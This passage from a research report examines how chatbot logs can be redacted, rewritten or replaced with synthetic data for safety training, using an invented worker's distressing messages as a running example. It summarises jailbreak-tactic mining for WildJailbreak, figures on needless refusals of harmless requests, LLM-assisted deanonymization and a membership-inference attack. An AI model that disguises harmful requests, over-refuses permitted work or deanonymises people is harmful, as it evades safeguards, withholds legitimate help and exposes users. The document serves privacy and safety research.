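| Original | Dear Colin, I have a stomach bug and can't work on 12 March. Ruth Amsel, 07700 900142. It's really my Behçet's, but Colin mustn't know. I haven't slept since 20 February. The glassworks in Marrowby would run better without me. |
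| Deletion | Dear , I have a stomach bug and can't work on . , . It's really my Behçet's, but mustn't know. I haven't slept since . The glassworks in would run better without me. |
| One placeholder per category | Dear PERSON, I have a stomach bug and can't work on DATE. PERSON, PHONE. It's really my Behçet's, but PERSON mustn't know. I haven't slept since DATE. The glassworks in PLACE would run better without me. |
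| Numbered placeholders | Dear PERSON-1, I have a stomach bug and can't work on DATE-1. PERSON-2, PHONE-1. It's really my Behçet's, but PERSON-1 mustn't know. I haven't slept since DATE-2. The glassworks in PLACE-1 would run better without me. |
| Consistent invented details | Dear Martin, I have a stomach bug and can't work on 23 February. Helen Marsh, 07700 900583. It's really my Behçet's, but Martin mustn't know. I haven't slept since 3 February. The glassworks in Calderby would run better without me. |

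Deletion leaves broken sentences, and a reader can't tell who mustn't know about the illness. Category placeholders restore the grammar but don't distinguish Ruth from her foreman. Numbered placeholders distinguish them, but a model trained on the resulting text may start writing "PERSON-1" to real users. Invented details avoid this and also help hide the redaction software's mistakes. If the software misses "Ruth" in one message, the name stands out among placeholders, but a reader can't tell it from invented names.

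*SHIELD* (2026) presents a collection of real clinical notes with invented identifiers and describes how to keep the replacements consistent. Its method moves every date in a patient's notes by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, which it calculates from the patient's identifier with a secret key. In the table, the dates move by 17 days, so Ruth's missed shift is still 20 days after her last good sleep.

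People then check a sample by hand. They often disagree, so they need a written rule. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents and compared their choices with labels the team had prepared. Participants agreed with 89.4% of the labels for details that always need removing, but with only 47.7% of the labels for details whose sensitivity depends on context. Ruth's glassworks would be a context-dependent detail.

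Finally, the company restricts access to the redacted copy, much as it should for the original. If it keeps a list matching real names to invented ones, anyone with the list and the redacted copy can reverse the replacement. Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues note in *Cloaked Classifiers* (2024) that text with names replaced this way still falls under the GDPR. The company should store the list separately or destroy it once the replacements are finished.

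### How Privacy Filter labels text

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 as a free model that can run on a laptop. According to its announcement, OpenAI uses a further-trained version in its own work, so the published scores don't show exactly how well that version protects ChatGPT users.

In the accompanying model card, OpenAI (2026) lists the model's eight categories of identifier: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores 33 possible labels for each one. Each category has four labels, which mark the beginning, inside or end of an identifier, or an identifier that is only one token long. The remaining label marks text to keep. In "Ruth Amsel called", assuming that each word is one token, "Ruth" should be labeled as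 the beginning of a name, "Amsel" as the end of one, and "called" as text to keep.

Choosing the best label for each token separately could produce nonsense, such as the end of a name that never began. The software instead scores whole sequences of labels. Leaving out small terms for the start and end of the text, the score of a sequence y is

S(y) = Σₜ [e(yₜ) + a(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

where e(yₜ) is the model's score for the label at position t, and a is a score for moving from one label to the next. The software rules out impossible moves and picks the sequence with the highest total. Users can change a so that the filter removes more text and misses fewer identifiers, or the reverse.

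None of Privacy Filter's eight categories covers an illness or an employer, so even if it worked perfectly, it would leave "Behçet's" and "glassworks" in the text. This is deliberate; according to the model card, the filter focuses on personal identifiers and often keeps context that isn't strongly tied to a person.

### Counting the identifiers that remain

Three measures describe how well a filter works. Let TP be the number of identifiers it finds, FP the number of harmless passages it removes by mistake, and FN the number of identifiers it misses. Then

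precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of removed passages that were identifiers, and recall is the share of identifiers that the filter removed. F1 combines the two into a single score, which is low if either is low.

For privacy, a filter is best judged by its recall, the share of identifiers it finds. If 1,000,000 conversations contain 200,000 identifiers, a filter with 96% recall misses 8,000. Privacy Filter's best-known score, on the synthetic texts of PII-Masking-300k, is also 96%, but that is its F1, which combines recall and precision. Its recall there was 98.0% and its precision 94.0%. At those rates, it would miss 4,000 identifiers and remove about 12,500 harmless passages. A filter with the two scores swapped would have the same F1 but miss 12,000 identifiers.

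OpenAI also reports an F1 of 97.4% after correcting mistakes in the dataset's labels. Nearly all of the gain is in precision, because the correction mostly adds labels for identifiers that the filter had found but the original labels lacked. Recall rises only to 98.1%.

These scores count tokens, so a filter that removes "Ruth" but leaves "Amsel" gets half the credit, even though the surname probably reveals more. When OpenAI counted only exact matches of whole identifiers, F1 on the uncorrected data fell from 96.0% to 92.6%. This stricter count also penalises the filter for harmless differences, such as removing a comma after a name.

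Names usually appear more than once in a conversation, and a single missed mention reveals the name. If a filter has a 96% chance of catching each mention, and its mistakes are independent, it has about an 82% chance (0.96⁵) of catching every mention of a name that appears five times. A simple remedy is to search the whole conversation for other copies of each name the filter finds.

Checking a sample by hand gives only a rough estimate of recall. Suppose reviewers mark 200 identifiers in 1,000 original conversations and find that the software caught 192. The estimated recall is 96%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 92% to 98%. Across the full million conversations, that range means roughly 4,000 to 15,000 missed identifiers.

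Recall can be much lower on harder text. In short English examples that OpenAI generated, recall was 86.3% when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the identifier, 70.5% when it came after, and 58.4% when there was no such phrase. For phone numbers, recall fell from 91.9% with the phrase in front to 31.8% without one. People in a chat often answer a question with only the number, so the filter should process the chatbot's question as well as the user's reply. The filter also missed about a third of identifiers with digits written as words.

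The results on medical questions are more worrying for someone like Ruth. On SPY, a set of synthetic medical and legal questions, OpenAI measured the filter's recall at 79.5% and its precision at 41.4%. After training on a tenth of SPY's training examples, the filter reached 96% on both. A company could probably improve its filter in the same way with a few hundred or thousand carefully labelled conversations of its own, although real conversations vary more than synthetic questions.

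Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the public version on 32 datasets. On SPY's medical questions, it found 81.8% of the identifiers, compared with 94.9% for the larger model GPT-4o. At that rate, 36,400 of the 200,000 identifiers in the example would remain. Precision was only 32.4%, partly because the dataset labels only the details of the person asking, so removing the doctor's name counts as an error.

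Uppala also reports F1 scores close to zero for Ukrainian and Persian. These scores probably overstate the weakness, because the test used news-style text, which mostly names public figures, and Privacy Filter is designed not to redact the names of public figures. In OpenAI's own test with synthetic private details, recall was 89.0% in Russian, 85.6% in Arabic and 80.1% in Hausa, the lowest of the languages tested. Users who write in less common languages may therefore get less protection.

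Larger models redact long, realistic documents better than the small Privacy Filter does. Brynjólfsson and colleagues score redactions from 0 to 1, adding credit for removing details that always need removing and subtracting for careless or unnecessary removals. On their 200 documents, Privacy Filter scored 0.58, while the best models from leading companies, equipped with software tools, averaged 0.71. On a smaller set that people had also redacted, models of this class scored 0.81 and people scored 0.77. A company could run the small filter on every conversation and send only health and legal conversations to its own large model.

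OpenAI acknowledges that Privacy Filter can miss initials, uncommon names and names that follow unfamiliar customs, and advises keeping human review for medical, legal and other sensitive text. Human reviewers see the private details that the software failed to hide, so it makes sense to have a few trusted employees review the text before hundreds of contractors see it.

### Identifying people without names

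Even if the filter had removed every identifier on its list, someone who recognised Ruth from one detail would learn everything else in the conversation. Her foreman knows nothing about her illness, but he knows who called in sick with a stomach bug that night. If he came across the redacted conversation, he would recognise the excuse and learn about her illness and suicidal thoughts.

A stranger has to work harder, but language models can help by inferring facts the writer never stated. If Ruth mentions the heat of the furnaces and a ferry that stops at ten, a model might guess her trade and narrow her home to a few towns. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites 2024 work by Staab and colleagues showing that models could infer people's location, occupation and income from clues scattered across their online posts. Human investigators can do this too, but models make it practical to try on thousands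 of people.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a model could identify people, not just infer facts about them. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarised their posts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A model with web search then correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

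People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so they are probably easier to find than most anonymous users. The team therefore also tested the model on interviews with scientists about how they use AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the model appears to have identified 9. It also named two people who did not fit the transcripts. The team had to judge the matches by hand because only Anthropic knows who the scientists are.

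Wen and Li avoided this uncertainty by building 822 artificial interviews around real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best models identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of these people. Three models with public weights had learned enough about them in training to identify 15% to 28% without searching the web, so blocking web search would not have prevented those identifications.

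The team then tested ways of protecting 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. Twelve attackers tried each version.

| Treatment of the text | Characters changed | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar details | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% |
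| Replacing personal details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After ordinary masking, at least one attacker could still identify 85.3% of these people. Replacing details with false ones worked better, but all twelve attackers failed on only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some attackers noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview and dismissed them as transcription errors. The test also made redaction easier than it would be for a company, because the defender had a list of each person's details to replace, while a company has only the chats.

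These percentages apply to people whom a model could already identify, so they are weak evidence of how many chatbot users are at risk. Wen and Li also searched for the participants in all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That figure is more relevant, but the interviews focus on people's work, which is often easy to look up. Ruth, who has published nothing, would probably be safe from a web search.

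Wen and Li describe three anonymisers that use language models to protect privacy. Staab and colleagues use a model as the attacker, and its successful guesses guide the next round of editing. IncogniText rewrites a text so that an attacker will guess wrongly, for example by giving Ruth a different occupation. RUPTA edits a text repeatedly, trying to balance privacy against usefulness. According to Wen and Li, the published tests of these anonymisers used attackers without web search. A model that can check its guesses online may be harder to fool.

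### What redaction removes from safety data

Stronger redaction can also hide the harm a classifier needs to recognise. Some filters also remove ages, and the invented messages in the table show how this might hide harm.

| Possible harm | Original message | With category placeholders | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking | Ana moved to 14 Mill Lane the day after the court order. When does she get home? | PERSON moved to ADDRESS the day after the court order. When does she get home? | Very little |
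| Doxxing (publishing private details to expose someone) | Post this under Ana Wirth's video: 14 Mill Lane. | Post this under PERSON's video: ADDRESS. | Whether the address is her home or a public office |
| Grooming | I'm 34. Kit is 13 and says I'm the only one who listens. | I'm AGE. PERSON is AGE and says I'm the only one who listens. | That an adult is writing about a child |
| Suicide risk | Tom's funeral was in May. I'll be with Tom by Sunday. | PERSON's funeral was in DATE. I'll be with PERSON by DATE. | That the writer expects to join someone who has died |

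Grooming detectors have relied on this kind of detail. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) describes a successful detector that checked for references to age and children, requests for personal data, and attempts to isolate a child from adults. Deleting a child's answer to "Where do you live?" removes the proof that the request worked but leaves the question.

Reviewers can also need health details to judge whether an answer is safe. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gives examples of answers that are harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who is pregnant or has alcohol use disorder. If redaction removes those details, a reviewer may mark a dangerous answer as safe, and training will then reward it.

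Only one experiment discussed here tested every kind of replacement on a safety classifier. Riabi and colleagues trained a model on forum and social media messages to judge how strongly a text calls for radical action, on a five-level scale. They trained it separately on the original messages and on each redacted version, then tested every model on original messages. The table shows F1 averaged over the five levels and over five training runs.

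| Training text | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| Identifiers deleted | 60.8 | 66.8 |
| One placeholder for everything | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| One placeholder per category | 59.9 | 62.3 |
| Numbered placeholders | 63.5 | 66.1 |
| Realistic invented details | 64.8 | 64.0 |

In English, realistic replacements preserved the classifier's performance, while deletion lowered its score by about four points and category placeholders by almost five. The French results didn't show this pattern, and the classifier scored higher with deletion than with the original text. The French messages contained fewer identifiers, and scores varied considerably between runs, by up to eight points for deletion. Each test set had only about 500 messages. The English result is a reason to try realistic replacements first, but it is too weak to establish how much they help.

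The replacements were also better than most software would produce. Human annotators chose them, often keeping wordplay and hints of the writer's origins, and left public figures and well-known events in place. A program that replaced an extremist username with "jane_doe" might lose a clue that the annotators had kept.

The other experiments that measured redaction's effects covered general tasks, not safety. Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, removed names, places, organisations, dates and similar details from standard tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell only from 95.8% to 95.5%. On a puzzle in which five people swap objects, its accuracy fell from 100% to 8.8%, because the same placeholder had replaced every name. When the team left the names in and removed only the other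 details, accuracy recovered to 95%.

A classifier may not need names to recognise some kinds of abuse, since a string of insults is abusive whoever sends it. But if one person threatens another and a third reports it, the classifier has to keep track of who did what. Replacing names with numbered placeholders or consistent invented names should preserve that information, although Pal and colleagues did not test either method.

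Developers usually apply a harm classifier to live messages, which still contain names, so a classifier trained on redacted logs would run on unredacted text. Pal and colleagues did not test this combination because they saw no practical use for it, but their other results suggest that a mismatch between training and test text can hurt performance. A model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing scored 90.4% when trained and tested on original text, 88.5% when trained and tested on redacted text, and 83.8% when trained on original text and tested on redacted text. Developers should therefore test a safety classifier on original messages, inside a restricted system, even if they train it on redacted ones.

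*Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) reports that models trained on original court documents to predict whether a state had violated someone's human rights performed almost as well on redacted ones. With category placeholders, one model's score stayed at 0.86 and the other two models' scores fell by 0.01 and 0.02. In one of the paper's medical examples, the software replaced "54-year-old" with a placeholder for a date. That hardly affects identifying a doctor's intent, but the same error would be serious in a grooming dataset, where age is crucial.

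There is even less evidence about chat models. *Psy-Insight* (2025) reports that models trained on its counselling conversations performed worse when real names were masked, but its account of its privacy measures doesn't give the size of the drop. The developers replaced the names with roles, such as "therapist" and "client", and with common first names and surnames. *CARE* (2026) describes training a crisis-support model on 800 anonymised sessions in Hebrew and 800 in Arabic, so redacted conversations can be used for this purpose. To measure how redaction affects safety, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on the original conversations and another on the redacted ones, then compare how often each gives an unsafe reply.

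Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) remark in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* that few researchers have studied the effects of training on redacted text, even though many medical models are trained this way. Until someone tests how redaction affects safety training, the cautious choice is to replace details with others that indicate the same risk. A filter could change a child's age from 13 to 12 but never to 21, keep "my ex-husband" while changing his name, and shift all dates by the same amount so that a threat still comes the day after a court order. For Ruth, it could change her name and town and leave her last messages intact, but the glassworks and the illness would remain and could still identify her.

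## Rewriting conversations or replacing them with synthetic ones

Redaction can leave the glassworks and the illness in Ruth's conversation, so a company may prefer to have a language model rewrite or replace it. The model can paraphrase what she wrote, swap the rare details for invented ones, or write a new conversation that shares only a pattern with hers. It can also generate conversations from written rules, without using any user logs. The more the new text differs from the original, the better it hides Ruth, but it may also lose the indirect wording that made her distress easy to miss. None of these methods has a formal privacy guarantee, unlike text generated with differential privacy, which the next section covers.

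### From paraphrase to written rules

The table shows what a model might write with each method. All the examples are invented.

| Method | Text | What remains of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Dear Colin, I have a stomach bug and can't work on 12 March. It's really my Behçet's, but Colin mustn't know. I haven't slept since 20 February. The glassworks in Marrowby would run better without me. | Everything |
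| Paraphrase | Please tell Colin a stomach bug will keep me off work on 12 March. The real reason is my Behçet's, which I'm hiding from him. I've been awake since 20 February, and the Marrowby glassworks would do better if I weren't there. | Every fact, in new words |
| Privacy-aware rewriting | Dear Martin, I have a stomach bug and can't work on 23 February. It's really my lupus, but Martin mustn't know. I haven't slept since 3 February. The bakery in Calderby would run better without me. | The excuse, the secret, the lost sleep and the last remark |
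| Generation from a summary ("tired worker wants a false sick note and feels useless") | Can you write me a sick note for tomorrow? I'm not really ill, just exhausted, and I feel useless at work. | The situation, without the hint of suicide |
| Generation from a pattern ("practical request hides suicidal thoughts") | Can you shorten this advert for my guitar? Any price is fine. I won't need it after Friday. | Only the pattern |
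| Generation from a rule ("ask suicidal users whether they are safe") | I am having suicidal thoughts and do not know who to talk to. Can you help me? | Nothing |

The pattern is further from Ruth's text than the summary is, but it preserves the danger better because whoever wrote it understood what made her conversation hard to interpret. A model that missed the hint will leave it out of its summary.

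*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* gives instructions for the two kinds of rewriting, with a fictional medical record as an example. For a plain paraphrase, the model must preserve every medical fact. The sentences change, but the patient's name, date of birth, street address and rare medicine stay the same. For a privacy-aware rewrite, the model must replace any detail unusual enough to help identify the patient with a plausible invented one, and leave common information alone. The patient gets a new name, birthday and address, and the made-up medicine "Mabsartinib" becomes imatinib, a real cancer drug, although the record mentions only high blood pressure and tooth decay. The names of many cancer drugs end in "-tinib", so the replacement also preserves a clue to the original.

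A rewriting model can detect details that are rare in general, but not those that would identify Ruth to someone who knows her, so it leaves in the mention of her stomach bug, which her foreman would recognise.

The same paper describes a method that summarises each record and then expands the summary into a new record. A company can also summarise many conversations together. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, does this. A model extracts short descriptions from each chat, leaving out identifiers. The system groups similar chats, discards small groups (such as those with fewer than 50 chats), and summarises the rest. Another model then rates each summary for privacy. If a month's logs contain only 30 conversations like Ruth's, a 50-chat minimum protects those users but removes the pattern that developers needed to see.

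### WildJailbreak: from real tactics to synthetic examples

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers used patterns in real logs to build WildJailbreak, a public set of synthetic safety examples. They took single-exchange conversations that a moderation system had flagged in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and kept the 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics for disguising a harmful request, such as changing its tone or format. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and for new ones. It found about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 5,688 kinds.

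Prompts from the logs used an average of 6.3 tactics, compared with 1.8 to 2.1 in three existing safety datasets. The comparison is biased towards the logs because the team had already selected prompts that fooled a model.

GPT-4 next wrote about 50,000 direct harmful requests in 13 categories of risk, and about as many harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about eliminating bacteria from raw sushi. Models then rewrote both kinds to disguise them, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each harmful request. This added about 83,000 disguised harmful requests and 79,000 similarly disguised harmless ones. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals to the harmful requests and helpful answers to the harmless ones, making 262,000 examples in total.

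None of these requests came from a user, so the method protects users' privacy fairly well. But GPT-4 also recorded an excerpt of the original prompt for each tactic. A company using the method on private logs would have to keep those excerpts away from the models that write the new examples.

The team trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on 300,000 general examples, with and without safety examples from WildJailbreak. The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful answers and how often they refused harmless requests that looked like attacks.

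| Safety examples added | Harmful answers: direct requests | Harmful answers: WildJailbreak's disguised requests | Harmful answers: older jailbreaks written by people | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
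| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

The first row makes the improvement look larger than it was because the team had removed all refusals from the general examples. With the refusals left in, the model gave harmful answers to 20.8% of direct requests, which is a fairer baseline.

When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless disguised requests, presumably because it had learned to treat the disguise as a sign of harm. When trained with all four kinds of example, it rarely refused needlessly. On a separate test with undisguised requests, needless refusals rose only from 8.4% to 8.8%. General ability hardly changed.

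The older jailbreaks are a better test than WildJailbreak's own disguised requests, which came from the same process as the training data. Training on direct requests, which GPT-4 wrote without using the logs, reduced harmful answers to these jailbreaks from 66.0% to 43.7%. Training on all four kinds of data reduced them to 14.0%. Disguised examples clearly helped, but the team did not try training on the 16,850 real prompts or on tactics a model had invented, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from real users' tactics and how much would have come from training on any disguised requests.

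This method would have missed Ruth's conversation because it had several exchanges, the moderation system would probably not have flagged it, and she wasn't trying to trick the model.

### Training classifiers on synthetic prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware, presents a harm classifier built without private logs. Models generated 1.26 million prompts from a written specification, and the company trained the classifier on 1.23 million of them and kept the rest for evaluation. The specification divides 46 policy areas into 2,940 narrow topics. For each harmful topic, a model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one with similar vocabulary, such as an arsonist's question and a fire investigator's, so the classifier can't rely on alarming words and has to learn to identify what the user wants. Harmless prompts make up 65% of the data.

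The smaller version of HaloGuard averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public tests, higher than any other open classifier the company tried, including one over 30 times larger. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. A developer can evidently build a good classifier without private logs.

HaloGuard's developers still relied on other people's writing. They considered ordinary synthetic prompts "too clean", so they had the generating model imitate the length, tone and vocabulary of real prompts and prompts from public benchmarks. They also had to correct for the model's tendency to write more than they asked for. Some of the imitated prompts came from the training portions of benchmarks, which may have helped the classifier on tests written in the same style.

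Generated text also repeats certain expressions too often. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, trained models to rewrite abusive messages politely, some on abuse written by people and others on abuse that language models had generated from neutral sentences. The most common swearword in the human data appeared 6,080 times, while the most common one in Qwen3 32B's output appeared 15,413 times.

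The rewriting model trained on abuse written by people scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Models trained on synthetic abuse made from the same collection of neutral sentences scored 0.428 to 0.459, or 5% to 11% lower. Those trained on synthetic abuse made from negative film reviews scored only 0.322 to 0.362, but the reviews also changed the subject matter. The test messages came from the same collection as the human training data, which gave the model trained on that data an advantage.

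Pletenev and colleagues blame the synthetic data's narrow vocabulary, which their figures only partly support. The human data contained the most distinct insults (390), but among the synthetic datasets, a wider variety of insults didn't reliably mean a better score. Heavy repetition of a few words may matter more than the number of different ones.

Safety training can also make a generator less likely to write convincing abuse. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 often failed to produce openly toxic text even when prompted to. Its method, which steers a generator away from neutral examples, often matched or beat real labelled data when there were few labels to start with.

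A model whose restrictions have been removed can still soften text when rewriting it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used uncensored models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and a moderation system no longer rated 16 of the rewrites as harmful. Tests on the other 184 rewrites and their original posts showed no significant difference between the two. This is some evidence that a close rewrite can replace real text in a safety test, although 184 pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference.

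More varied training data doesn't always make a chatbot safer. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on human text, on text from one model, and on text from several. Less varied data increased the risk of harmful answers in a small Llama model, while more varied data increased it in a 70-billion-parameter one. A developer can't assume that a result from a small model will hold for a large one.

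A specification also covers only the failures that its writers thought of. Someone writing one before the WildTeaming study might have listed something like the 35 tactics the researchers found by hand, and would have missed many of the 5,688 kinds that turned up later. (The automatic grouping was probably finer than the researchers' own, so the real gap is smaller than these numbers suggest.)

Once developers know about a failure, they can explore it well with synthetic prompts. *NodeSyn* (2026) describes synthetic questions about self-harm that gain nuance and context at each level. The most developed questions drew riskier answers from mainstream models, yet independent safety classifiers reported violation rates of only 0.06% to 4.21%. *NodeSyn* suggests that these classifiers recognise explicit content but miss context. A real conversation like Ruth's could show developers what context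 to add.

### Simulated users are too easy to help

To replace a whole conversation, a model has to play the user as well as the chatbot. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They reduced each one to a short description of its task, such as writing a CV for an accounts assistant, and asked models to act as a user with that task. The table shows what real and simulated users wrote.

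| User | Messages per conversation | Words per conversation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 418 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 2.0 |
| UserLM, trained on real users' messages | 7.4 | 90 | 10.8 |

Real people wrote about 21 words per message, while GPT-5.2 wrote about 131 when simulating users. The simulated users also praised the chatbot much more and said more about their relationships and plans. Liu, Yun and colleagues warn that tests with simulated users can make a chatbot look better than it is. For example, a simulated Ruth might mention her illness, her foreman and her despair in the first message, where even a weak model would detect the danger.

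The simulated users also sometimes asked for different things than real users did. In conversations about job applications, real people mostly asked the chatbot to write or change something, while the users simulated by GPT-4o-mini asked how to do it themselves. A failure that happens while the chatbot is polishing an email, as it did with Ruth, would therefore come up less often in the simulated conversations.

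Some models ended conversations early, but the experiment can't show how much simulation shortens long ones. The software made every simulated user write at least four messages and ended the conversation after ten, so a conversation that became dangerous at the thirtieth message could not occur.

Other studies found similar differences in style. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of those GPT-4o wrote as a user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users wrote "please", "thank you" or an apology in 39.2% of their messages, while people did so in 19.9%. But the simulated users' messages were about as long as people's, so wordiness depends on the model and the instructions. According to *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), real customers can be blunt and confrontational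 when a service fails, whereas simulated customers stay polite. This politeness could hide how a chatbot treats someone who is angry with it.

Even when a model reconstructs individual messages, the results differ from real ones. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares 998 WildChat messages with a model's reconstructions of them. A judge model rated the real messages 4.07 on average for resembling a user and the reconstructions 2.94. It preferred the real message in 63.2% of pairs and the reconstruction in 11.8%. The largest difference was in how much information the writer gave at once.

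Training a simulator on real conversations makes its simulated users more realistic. *TRACER* (2026) reports that 94% to 99% of the users simulated by Gemini and Doubao models in customer-service dialogues lacked human imperfections such as typos and unfinished sentences. A small model trained for the task did much better. UserLM, which was trained on WildChat, also came closest to real users on most of the measures Liu, Yun and colleagues used, though its vocabulary was much narrower. Some of their test conversations also came from WildChat, which probably helped UserLM. A company that trained such a simulator on its own logs would get more realistic users, but the simulator could memorise and repeat what real people wrote.

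### Private information in synthetic text

When a model rewrites conversations one at a time, the clearest risk is that it keeps a private detail from the original. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) describes an audit that looks for leaks by comparing the meaning of synthetic and original texts. The audit found leaks even after extensive rewriting, so searching for copied phrases isn't enough. Summaries can also leak, and *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from those Clio produces.

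A company could instead fine-tune a model on its logs and have it write new conversations. None of these would correspond to Ruth's, but together they might still reveal that hers was in the training data. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Canary's Echo* with 43,000 excerpts from film reviews and 120,000 news articles. They prepared 1,000 test texts, called canaries, added a random half of them to the training data 12 times each, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on that data. The model then generated as many texts as the original dataset contained. The attacker saw only the generated texts and had to work out which canaries had been in the training data.

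The best attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text. It estimates the probability that word v follows word u as

P(v | u) = [C(u, v) + 1] / [C(u) + V]

where C(u, v) is the number of times the pair appears, C(u) is the number of times u appears, and V is the number of different words. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole canary, which the attacker compares with its average score on synthetic text from four reference models. Suppose that training on Ruth's messages makes 20 of her word pairs 5% more probable each. Nobody would notice any one of these changes, but together they make her text 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times as probable.

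Meeus and colleagues measured how often the attack ranks a canary from the training data above one that was left out, where guessing would score 0.5. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text scored 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news, although the paper's introduction gives 0.71 and 0.66. An attacker who could see the fine-tuned model's probabilities scored 0.91 and 0.99 on the same canaries. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model.

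These results are mostly reassuring for Ruth. Her conversation would normally appear once, not 12 times, and the attacker in this experiment could train reference models on the rest of the private data, which outsiders can rarely do. But a company can't rule out this kind of leak by reading the synthetic text. In a related test with film reviews, the synthetic text contained on average 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences when the canary was in the training data, and 4.1 when it wasn't.

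Random secrets, like the locker code described earlier, are poor canaries for this purpose. The fine-tuned model may memorise the code but is unlikely to write it in a film review, and the attack did little better than chance on very unusual texts. Canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending worked best, with a score of 0.76 for film reviews. A company that planted only random codes could wrongly conclude that its synthetic conversations reveal nothing.

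### Privasis: private-looking records about nobody

The surest way to keep Ruth out of a synthetic dataset is to generate it without using any logs. Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) produced 1.4 million invented records this way in *Privasis*, including medical histories, legal documents, bank records and text messages. The records average 527 words and contain 55 million labelled details in total.

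The process starts with a first name from a public US list. A model invents a profile for that person, then a type of document and a reason for it to exist, and writes a draft. It revises the draft up to three times. Since repeated revision made the records more alike, the program scores each revision on two things:

score = α × (judge's preference for the revision) + β × (gain in variety)

The judge is another model that looks for specific and realistic details. The gain in variety measures how much more the revision would spread out the meanings in a sample of finished records than the current draft would. α and β set each part's weight, and the program accepts only revisions that score above 0.5.

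Seven reviewers who didn't know where the texts came from judged 113 of 128 Privasis records natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 records written by people. Privasis also had a more varied vocabulary than five human-written collections. However, each of those collections covers a narrow field, such as hospital notes, so some of the difference probably comes from Privasis's wider range of documents.

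The team also checked whether the model had described real people from its own training data. A search tool reported exact matches for 3 of 100 profiles, but the matched people's ages and contact details differed from those in the profiles. An automated check of 1,000 profiles found no real people.

Privasis is most useful for training and testing redaction software, because developers know every private detail in it and can share it freely. In one test, models had to remove or generalise some details and keep others. GPT-5 correctly hid 90% of the details it was supposed to, but it handled only 70% of records without a mistake. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on Privasis, handled 72.5% without a mistake and is small enough for a company or user to run locally. The test included only records that the researchers' own redaction process had handled perfectly, and the small model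 had learned from the same process, which may have given it an advantage. On harder records, GPT-5 succeeded 13% of the time and the small model 12%.

Privasis can't replace chat logs for finding out how a chatbot fails. Its records are not conversations with a chatbot, so they contain no bad replies to learn from. Kim and colleagues chose ages and incomes uniformly at random, so the collection can't show how common a problem is. They also removed profiles of people under 18, but a grooming classifier needs examples that involve children. They removed records of fewer than 64 words too, which would have excluded the message in which Ruth wrote that everyone would be better off without her.

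## Training and generating data with differential privacy

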